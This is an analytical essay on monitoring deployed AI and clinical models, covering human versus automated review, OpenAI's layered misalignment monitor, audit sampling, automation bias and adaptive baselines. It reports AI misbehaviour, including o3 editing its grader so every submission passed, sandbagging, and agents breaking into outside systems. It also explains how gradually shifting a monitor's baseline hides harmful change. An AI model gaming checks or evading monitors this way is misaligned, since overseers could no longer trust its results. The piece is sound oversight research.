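A monitor can predict every failure early by predicting failure all the time, as the driving tests show, so a warning time means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The monitor's probabilities should also match what happens. Of all the runs it gives an 80% chance of staying safe, about 80% should stay safe. Checking this requires recorded or simulated runs in which no one intervened, because acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right.

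For failure rates, Williams and colleagues used a score based on how probable the forecast made the observed result. If a forecaster predicts a rate p, and K of N replies turn out to be bad, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))

A lower score is better, and nobody can improve their score on average by reporting a rate they don't believe. To compare categories, the team divides the score by N.

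This score penalizes overestimates more than underestimates that are wrong by the same factor, which is odd for safety work. Suppose 10 of 100,000 replies are bad. A forecast of 2 scores about 8 points worse than a perfect forecast, while a forecast of 50 scores about 24 points worse, although both are wrong by a factor of five. The low forecast is more dangerous because it gives developers a false sense of security, as Jones and colleagues point out. Common failures also dominate the total. A fivefold error is penalized 30 times as much in a category with 300 bad replies as in one with 10, even if the rarer kind does far more harm. Developers should therefore publish the forecast and the outcome for each category, as OpenAI did, and show whether each forecast was too high or too low.

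They should also finalize the forecasts before anyone sees the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered theirs in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts in April, still before looking at the results.

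## The case for automated review and the case for human decisions

Once a monitor has flagged a case, a person or a machine has to decide whether to block the reply, suspend the account or do nothing. In automated review the machine decides, while in recommender-assisted review a person decides with advice from the machine. Hardly anyone wants to use one method for everything. The dispute is about which decisions need a person, and whether a person who sees only the cases a machine has selected is really deciding.

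### Too much to read

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor OpenAI described in March ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read each agent's reasoning and tool use after the session and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of records and sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day. Reading even 10 million records at three minutes each would have taken nearly 600 people working full time for those five months.

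A single incident can pose the same problem for investigators. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person would need roughly 100 hours to read a two-million-token transcript. METR had AI models do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000.

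A second reason to automate is speed, because no reviewer can keep up with an agent that acts every two seconds. A third is consistency. Two reviewers may disagree about the same message, and one reviewer may be stricter in the morning than at the end of a shift. A machine applies one standard throughout, and the operator can test that standard by rerunning old cases with only the user's name or dialect changed. This test works badly on people because they remember cases. But a machine also repeats its mistakes, so if it misclassifies a slang term as a threat, it will block everyone who uses the term.

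Automation also spares people some very unpleasant work. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who said that reviewing violent and abusive material had damaged their mental health.

### What a person adds

A security engineer and an attacker can send the same request, and a human reviewer can phone the customer to find out which of them sent it. An automated system can also get some of this context if it is allowed to look for it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the example of a bank that screens payments with two models and can pay for the account's recent transactions or a report on device activity. Either is worth buying if the expected gain in accuracy covers the fee. Human reviewers have the greatest advantage when the relevant facts are not in any database, or when the people who wrote the policy didn't foresee the case.

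Accountability is harder to automate. A user who has lost an account wants someone to explain the decision and, if it was wrong, reverse it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain when a platform removes their content or suspends their account, and it bars most platforms from deciding those complaints solely by automated means, though the first decision can still be automatic.

Appeals also help the operator, because each successful one reveals a false alarm. They don't reveal misses, because people don't appeal when the system fails to flag them. A right of appeal does little good if the reviewer has one minute per case and nearly always confirms the automated decision.

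### The rule for handing over a case

Researchers call this problem "learning to defer". In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), which mentions content moderation as one setting, a model learns either to decide a case or to pass it to an expert. The rule is to hand over a case when

expected loss if the machine decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of review

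*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) writes the right-hand side as a penalty for each expert error plus a fixed penalty for asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the equivalent condition that asking an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for asking.

To apply the rule, let p be the probability that a case is harmful, M the loss from missing a harmful case, and F the loss from acting against a harmless one. The expected loss is p × M if the machine ignores the case and (1 − p) × F if it acts. The machine should choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

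Here are two invented cases. In the first, a chatbot's reply may be insulting. In the second, a user's conversations suggest that the user may be planning an attack, and the operator must decide whether to report them to the police. A trained investigator would miss 10% of real plots and wrongly report 2% of innocent users.

| | Possible insult | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm (p) | 50% | 2% |
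| Cost of a miss (M) | $1 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of acting wrongly (F) | $1 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss, machine decides | $0.50 | $19,600 |
| Expected loss, person decides | $0 at best | $2,392 |
| Cost of review | $1.50 | $200 |

The machine should decide about the insult. The expected loss from its decision is highest when p is 50%, at a third of the cost of review, so even a perfect reviewer would not be worth paying for. Reviewing 10,000 such replies a day would cost $15,000 and prevent at most $5,000 of harm. The possible attack should go to the investigator, because that reduces the total expected cost from $19,600 to $2,592.

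The machine should hand the second case to the investigator only if p is between about one in 1,500 and about 16%. Below that range, the investigator's fee and occasional wrongful reports outweigh the few plots the investigator would find, so the machine should ignore the case. Above it, under the rule, the machine should report the case to the police automatically, because the investigator would wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real plots. At p = 17%, the machine would send the police to about five innocent people for every guilty one, without anyone having looked at the evidence.

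Many people would reject that result, and I think the case for human decisions is clearest here. The calculation includes errors but not the wrong done to someone when the police arrive before anyone has heard their side. An operator can raise F until the rule gives a more acceptable answer, or require that a person approve every report to the police. Requiring approval is easier to explain to the people affected.

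Any harm done while a case waits for human review also counts against that review. When waiting is dangerous and refusing does little harm, as with a request for help with a chemical weapon, the automated system can refuse immediately and leave any appeal to a person.

Operators also need to know how well the person would have done, which they often can't observe. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* notes that the losses of unconsulted experts are generally unavailable. An operator who never sends people a certain type of case won't learn whether they would have decided it better than the machine.

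### Which cases to review first

When reviewers don't have time for every case that passes the test, the operator should rank cases by how much each hour of review would reduce the expected loss. In the example, two hours of reviewing the possible attack save about $17,000.

Ranking by the probability of harm is simpler but can waste reviewers' time, because it puts the most obvious cases at the top, where a person will seldom change the decision. An insult with a 99% probability would rank far above the possible attack at 2%, even though the expected loss from letting the machine remove the insult is one cent.

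Whichever score the operator uses to rank cases, the ranking determines which ones people review. If the team can handle 50 cases a day, the case ranked 51st is in effect closed automatically, without human review.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers followed by human response. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and need little compute. Layer 1 is a model that acts as a reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation. OpenAI designed the system to detect misaligned models and unauthorised agent behaviour early enough for responders to intervene before an incident escalates.

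This extends the cascades used for real-time checks. The later layers also do some of an investigator's work, so responders don't have to start from raw records. The design makes good use of people's limited attention, but they can respond only to what reaches them. If four automated layers ran in sequence and each passed on 90% of the real problems it received, about 66% of the problems would reach people.

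OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (in which testers try to defeat it) and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are ones that somebody noticed, and people design simulated attacks around failures they can imagine. The audits can reveal problems outside both groups if the auditors also read records that no layer flagged.

### Auditing what nobody flagged

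Suppose a monitor checks a million records in a month and flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm that 400 of those are harmful. The reviewers now know that 20% of the flags were correct, but however carefully they read the flagged records, they can't learn from them whether the monitor missed ten harmful records or ten thousand.

Reviewing a random sample of the 998,000 unflagged records would show roughly how many harmful ones the monitor missed. If reviewers read 5,000 and find two harmful records, the estimated share is 0.04%, or about 400 of the 998,000. In that case, the monitor caught only about half of the harmful records.

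The estimate is rough because it rests on two cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to about 1,440 missed records, or a miss rate of 11% to 78%. Even if the sample had contained no missed records, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at about 600, a miss rate of 60%. Random audits can therefore reveal that a monitor misses many records, but they are bad at proving that it misses few.

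Reviewers can get more from the same hours by sampling unevenly. They might read one in ten of the 20,000 records that scored just below the threshold and one in 326 of the rest, which again makes about 5,000. To estimate the total, they count each harmful record from the first group as ten and each from the second as 326. This gives a much better estimate of the harmful records just below the threshold, but a worse one for the low-scoring records, which would include any type of harm that the monitor doesn't recognise at all.

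OpenAI's sampling method LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find data of high value for safety evaluation. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Targeted searches like this can find more failures per hour than reading records at random, but the operator can't estimate a failure rate from the results without knowing how likely each record was to be chosen. They may also miss failures that the models choosing the records don't detect, so a purely random sample is still worth reviewing.

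A model can also read the records in an audit. OpenAI tested its forecasts on WildChat conversations. For each of five models, it had GPT-5 Thinking grade new replies to about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, checking for 19 categories of misbehaviour. A person spending three minutes on each reply would need about 5,000 hours to grade one model's replies. But an automated audit misses whatever the grading model misses, so people still have to read some of the records to measure how much it misses.

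### How well model reviewers agree with people

Hall and Thompson tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as reviewers on a METR dataset of agent transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which it hides its abilities. All five models agreed with the human label on a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work so that every submission passed.

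Much of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers typically produce it by telling a model to sabotage the task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. The miss rate for sandbagging that arises on its own could be quite different.

A false alarm rate of 5% is also high for routine monitoring. If ten of 10,000 sessions involve sandbagging, such a reviewer will catch eight of them and wrongly flag about 500 others. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

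The second use works because known errors can be subtracted:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the reviewer flags 5.75% of sessions, the true share is 0.75 / 75, or 1%. But this result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate is really 5.5% on live traffic, the true share is only about 0.3%. For misbehaviour much rarer than the false alarm rate, I would not trust the estimate without fresh human labels.

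METR also found that its reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The summary that reaches a human reviewer may therefore repeat an agent's plausible excuse, so the reviewer should be able to see the original passages. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts under METR's original prompt. When a model refuses, the monitor should send the transcript to a person and never record it as harmless.

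### Automation bias

People tend to defer too much to a machine's recommendations, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and was shown a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

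| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Deferring can still be sensible. By these figures, an inexperienced radiologist would get 65% of ratings right with a system that is right 75% of the time, and 74% with one that is right 90% of the time. If the same person scored 65% alone, the better system would help. But operators usually add a human reviewer to catch the machine's errors, and the last column shows how often the reviewer does so. Average accuracy can be fairly high even when the reviewer misses most of those errors.

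### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many alarms may start ignoring them. The best field evidence comes from medicine, where software has for decades warned doctors about prescriptions. Most of these warnings come from simple rules, so this evidence is about how people respond to alarms in general.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 medication alerts over three years. Doctors overrode 53% of them. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53% of those to be appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys at similar rates, about 77% and 78%, but 92% of the allergy overrides were judged appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney ones. An operator therefore can't tell from the override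 rate alone whether the alarms are bad or the people reading them are inattentive, and has to check a sample of dismissed alarms to find out.

Repeated alerts seem to contribute more to alert fatigue than a heavy workload does. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that they accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, while workload had no clear effect of its own. Merging duplicate alarms about the same account or agent may therefore be an easy improvement to AI monitoring.

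### Judging before seeing the recommendation

One possible remedy for automation bias is to hide the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The procedure therefore made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. It did not lengthen the task, which removes one common objection to it.

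Hiding the machine's verdict makes most sense when the reviewer is there to check the machine, as with a suspension or a report to the police. Hiding it may do more harm than good when the machine is much more accurate than the reviewer. In both cases, it gives the operator a record of what people decide without help. The operator needs this record to apply the hand-over rule, and can't get it from reviewers who have already seen the machine's answer.

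In monitoring, though, hiding the verdict is not enough, because reviewers who know that a monitor flagged every case in their queue will expect to find something wrong. An operator can fix this by mixing the random sample of unflagged records into the queue without marking which records were flagged.

Mixing the flagged and unflagged records may also make the audit more accurate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Harmful records are even rarer in an audit of 5,000 unflagged records if only two or three are harmful. If the operator shuffles those records together with the 2,000 flagged ones from the earlier example, nearly 6% of the combined set is harmful.

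In a related method, airport software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A monitoring team could similarly plant cases with known answers among its alarms. The planted cases would have to look real, or reviewers would learn to recognise them and the measured miss rate would be too low.

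## Whether an adaptive monitor can tell harmless change from harm

Suppose the error rate of the bank's fraud model starts at 5.0% and rises by 0.05 percentage points every week. An alarm goes off when the rate is 1.5 points above the baseline. One monitor uses a fixed baseline of 5.0%, and the other uses the average of the previous eight weeks. Leaving out random noise, the two monitors would give these readings:

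| Week | Error rate | Eight-week baseline | Gap from eight-week baseline | Gap from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.275% | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 6.0% | 5.775% | 0.225 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 6.5% | 6.275% | 0.225 | 1.5 (alarm) |
| 52 | 7.6% | 7.375% | 0.225 | 2.6 |

The adaptive baseline rises as fast as the error rate, so its alarm never goes off. At 100,000 payments a week, the model makes about 69,000 extra errors over the year. With the fixed baseline, the bank gets an alarm in week 30, after about 23,000 extra errors.

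A more sensitive chart, such as a cumulative sum chart, doesn't help if it uses the same moving baseline. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the gap of 0.225 points is 0.45 standard deviations. The chart subtracts 0.5 standard deviations each week, so its total would stay at zero. Against the fixed baseline, it would raise an alarm in week 15. A longer window helps only a little. With a window of w weeks, the gap settles at 0.05 × (w + 1) / 2 points, so it would reach 1.5 points only with a 59-week window, and by then the error rate would be nearly 8%. ADWIN, which sets its own window length, should eventually report the drift, but it would then treat the newer, worse weeks as normal.

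Real declines can be slower still. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. On patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients than it had originally. That decline averages about 0.02 percentage points a week over the years between.

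The example assumes that the rise is harmful. If the bank had been moving steadily into markets where fraud is harder to recognise, 7.6% might be the best any model could do, and the alarm in week 30 would be a nuisance. The weekly error rates would be identical in both cases. Supporters of adaptive monitoring need other evidence to tell the cases apart, and they would like to get it without waiting for labels.

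### Sepsis alerts before and during COVID-19

Hospitals usually find out what happened to their patients, so medicine offers some of the best evidence on this question. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported about 0.76 to 0.83, according to the guide *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026). The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight patients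 with an alert had sepsis.

Monitoring the inputs would not have revealed that the model was missing two thirds of the cases. The model could perform badly without anything changing at the hospital, so a monitor that learned what was normal from the hospital's own data would have classified the missed cases as normal. A comparison with Epic's development data might have shown that the patients differed, but not how many cases the model was missing.

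Outcomes can show whether a change is harmful only if people agree on what to count. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, and he considered it too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

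The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patient population. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a case of concept drift.

In this case, monitoring without labels would have shown a change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. But the study did not measure accuracy. The hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so their remaining patients were sicker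 on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

An adaptive threshold that held alerts at 9% of patients would have removed about 770 alerts a day across the 24 hospitals, whether or not the patients flagged by those alerts had sepsis. Three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses complained that there were too many.

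### What inputs can and cannot show

Suppose the share of patients with fever rises from 10% to 30% at two hospitals. At the first, the extra fevers have the same causes as before, and one in five feverish patients still has sepsis. At the second, a virus causes most of the extra fevers, and only one in 20 feverish patients has sepsis. If the patients' records otherwise look the same, a monitor that checks only inputs will respond the same way at both hospitals, so it will either raise a false alarm at the first or miss the problem at the second.

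*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without any restriction on how the data may change, more unlabelled cases give a more precise picture of the inputs but no information about how those inputs now relate to the correct answers. A designer can avoid this limit by assuming, for example, that the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same, but that assumption rules out concept drift, one of the harms the monitor is supposed to detect. WATCH avoids the problem by using the correct answers.

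Recent experiments have produced both false alarms and missed harm. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), five detectors that do not measure harm easily distinguished new data from old on four datasets, including one on hospital readmissions for diabetes. Yet the models' accuracy had not fallen by more than 4.84 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. That threshold depends on the sample size, and a hospital might well care about a smaller drop. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors of its 22 inputs gave no reliable signal.

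The most encouraging evidence for label-free monitoring comes from seven hospitals in Toronto. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, using a 14-day window. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two laboratory tests, and the model's performance did worsen for several groups of patients, including a 0.12 drop in AUROC for people with respiratory disease. When two other hospitals upgraded a third test, the monitor detected no shift.

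The 14-day window also detected a shift in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown, that a comparison of the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data missed. Updating the model after such signals worked better than leaving it unchanged.

The monitor detected these shifts without labels, but the researchers needed patient outcomes to establish that the shifts were harmful. They had also chosen situations they expected might cause harm, so the study provides little evidence about how often ordinary harmless changes would set off the monitor.

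What an operator monitors also matters. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in routine use at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Its main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate. For a system that predicted transfers to intensive care, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but the risks it gave them were increasingly wrong.

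Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with this decline. Missing inputs were clearly associated with it in all four systems, and late data in three. Both tended to appear before or alongside the loss of calibration, and staff could see them immediately, while outcome labels took between a day and eight weeks to arrive. A hospital could therefore treat missing or late data as a reason to check outcomes early. But the study covered only four systems, so it cannot show that fixing the missing data would have restored the models' calibration.

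### When a correct warning looks wrong

The slope fell most in the two systems that actively alerted staff to high-risk patients. Those systems also had the worst data problems, which may explain the whole decline. But some of the decline could have occurred because the warnings worked, since patients whom doctors treat after a warning fall ill less often than the model predicted.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients. The model flags 100 of them, and 40 of those would deteriorate without treatment. Another ten would deteriorate among the 900 it doesn't flag. Doctors then treat everyone the model flagged and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations:

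| | If nobody acts | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 10 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that appear correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of deteriorations the model appears to catch | 80% | 50% |

The model is as good as before but appears much worse, so a fixed monitor would raise an alarm about a success. An adaptive monitor might adjust to the change, but it would also adjust to a real decline of the same size. If the hospital retrained the model on these outcomes, the model would learn that such patients are at low risk and might stop flagging them.

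Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction count as correct. The researchers warn that this may have inflated their results, though the overall rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced.

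### Correcting for treatment

The most direct remedy is to hide the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy, but it also withholds a warning that might save someone's life. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, instead estimate how many bad outcomes the model prevented and add them back:

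true share of correct warnings = observed share + prevented cases / number of warnings

true catch rate = 1 − missed cases / (observed cases + prevented cases)

In the example, the first formula gives 10% + 30/100, or 40%. The second gives 1 − 10/(20 + 30), or 80%. Both match the figures for a hospital where nobody acts.

To estimate how many cases were prevented, the hospital needs to know how many more patients doctors treat because of the model and how much treatment lowers those patients' risk. If doctors treat 100 more patients and treatment lowers their risk by an average of 30 percentage points, the extra treatment prevents 30 cases. In the team's simulations, raising the treatment rate by 16 percentage points made the catch rate look about 40% worse than it was, and the share of correct warnings about 65% worse. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

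The correction is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. Suppose the treatment lowers risk by 15 points, but the hospital assumes 30. With the same observed outcomes, the true share of correct warnings would be 25%, but the formula would still give 40%, and the hospital would fail to notice a much worse model. Estimates from ordinary records assume that the data include everything that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill, which nobody can verify. Ansari and colleagues' method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

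Another approach monitors only the patients whom doctors didn't treat, and compares those with the same predicted risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. The second is that doctors may act on information missing from the records, but the resulting bias stays constant.

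Suppose that 15% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% fell ill last year, because doctors had treated the sicker ones. If the bias is constant and the figure is 25% this year, the ten-point rise is real, because subtracting one year's figure from the other cancels the bias. But if doctors come to trust the model and treat nearly everyone with a high predicted risk, few untreated patients remain for comparison, and the monitor takes longer to detect a decline.

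Feng and colleagues also applied their monitor to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When they left the model unchanged, the monitor raised an alarm during the pandemic. When they kept retraining the model, its predictions stayed well calibrated. The monitor used a fixed test in which it checked whether patients with a given predicted risk still fell ill at the same rate. The result is therefore evidence for adaptive models, but not for letting a monitor redefine acceptable performance. Feng and colleagues stress that the data used for retraining must be kept separate from the monitoring data.

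### Moving the baseline on purpose

An adaptive baseline also gives people a way to hide a change. Anyone who can influence the data it learns from can shift the baseline in steps too small to trigger an alarm. The monitor accepts each step as normal, so the total change can become very large. In the opening example, the eight-week baseline would miss any steady rise of less than a third of a point a week, or about 17 points a year.

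An attacker could gradually shift the monitor's baseline so that unusual behaviour looks ordinary, and a team that wants to keep its model in service could do the same. Checking each week's data more carefully offers limited protection because no single week looks suspicious. The operator needs to compare current behaviour with an earlier record that neither the attacker nor the team can change, and to restrict which data the baseline can learn from.

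### A frozen reference and a cap

One compromise is to let the baseline adapt but keep a frozen copy of the original, and to limit how far the two can differ without someone's approval. Suppose the bank sets the limit at one percentage point. In the opening example, the eight-week baseline passes 6.0% in week 25, five weeks before the simple fixed alarm would go off, and a person has to decide whether to accept the change. The limit has to trigger its own alarm, because if it only stopped the baseline at 6.0%, the ordinary alarm would not go off until the error rate reached 7.5%, in week 50.

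A new market that raises the normal error rate to 5.5% would not reach the cap, so the monitor could adjust without anyone's approval. Two such changes would reach it, and the bank would then need someone to approve a new reference, as it would with fixed rules. The cap doesn't help the monitor tell harmful change from harmless change, but it limits how much of either the monitor can accept before a person investigates. This makes the monitor safer than an uncapped adaptive one and less work than a fixed one.

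The frozen reference needs to include outcomes, because limiting how much the inputs change would not limit the harm from concept drift. An example plan in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, uses both kinds of limit. The hospital would re-validate its model if the share of patients with the condition shifted by more than 10% or if AUROC fell below 0.72.

People should also find the cause of a shift before they accept a new baseline or retrain the model. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which mistaking one kind of shift for another led to a correction that made the predicted risks less accurate. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends treating retraining as one option after an investigation, never as an automatic response.

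Choosing the limits is difficult. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a monitor for clinical risk models on 48 artificial shifts. Raising its threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms to less than a fifth, but a degraded model then scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm, up from about 1,800. At six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from one of three groups of test runs, and seven of the eight misses came from another. A limit that works well at one hospital may therefore work badly at another.

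### What comparison would settle the dispute

None of these studies ran fixed and adaptive monitors side by side on a live system. Researchers could do this by giving the same data to a fixed monitor, an adaptive one, and an adaptive one with a frozen reference and a cap. They would first tune all three to the same false alarm rate on past data from uneventful periods. Staff would not see the alarms during the trial, because their response to one monitor's alarm could affect the results of the others. An independent safety board should see the alarms and be able to step in.

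Researchers would also need outcomes measured independently of the alarms. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could re-read a random selection of the X-rays an AI system has cleared. Experts could similarly label a random sample of cases every week, without knowing what the model predicted or whether any monitor had raised an alarm. Where doctors act on the model's warnings, the researchers would have to correct for the effects of treatment or, where ethical, withhold some warnings at random. They should define a harmful change before the trial starts, for example as a specified loss of calibration in any large group of patients.

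The main result should be the number of patients exposed to a degraded model before each monitor raised an alarm. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes minimising this exposure as a possible goal of monitoring, as opposed to just estimating performance. The researchers would also count alarms about harmless changes and the staff hours needed to investigate them.

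Such a trial would have to be large. Even if it included 50 harmful changes and a monitor caught 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 67% to 89%. A single hospital might need decades to see 50 harmful changes. Few hospitals could join quickly, since only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for monitoring after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

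The trial should also run for at least two years, because a short one would mostly test sudden changes, which are the easiest for an adaptive monitor to catch. If the adaptive monitor caught slow declines about as early as the fixed one and raised fewer needless alarms, the case for fixed baselines would be much weaker. If it came to treat those declines as normal and the capped version caught them, hospitals would have good reason to require the cap.

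## Whether monitoring can find problems nobody has defined

A trial of that kind can only count harms that its designers have defined in advance. Deployed systems also fail in ways that nobody has defined, and classifiers are poor at finding these failures because they flag cases that resemble their training examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a biological safety classifier that the company built to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. Two researchers on state-supported programmes used Claude to work on venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or new weapons. The classifier let most of this work through, as its designers had intended.

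Sceptics conclude that a new kind of harm is discovered only after it has done damage, because nobody can write a rule for something they haven't imagined, and a reviewer who reads an example may not recognise it. Recent experience gives them some support. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied ten kinds of hidden agenda that could shape a model's answers and manipulate its users, and found all ten in deployed models. In their stress tests, detection ran into the base-rate problem unless the false alarm rate was extremely low. Emerging vulnerabilities lack even the definitions that those ten kinds had.

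The more hopeful view is that even an unforeseen harm leaves traces, such as a burst of similar requests or a group of accounts acting together. An analyst can search for unusual patterns without knowing what they mean. The two views are compatible, because an operator may notice a pattern early and understand the harm only later.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) developed at Anthropic, is the best-documented search tool of this type. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out personal details. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm groups the embeddings. K-means starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats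 until the groups settle.

A language model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short summary. Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad topics, such as writing assistance, and work down to thousands of narrow ones. The analyst can also colour the groups on a map, for example by how often Claude refused the request, and look into any that seem odd. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

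To validate Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio describes common topics accurately, but it doesn't show whether analysts can use it to find a new harm. A more relevant test would be to hide a few dozen examples of an unfamiliar misuse among a million real conversations and see whether analysts find them without being told they are there.

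### What Clio uncovered

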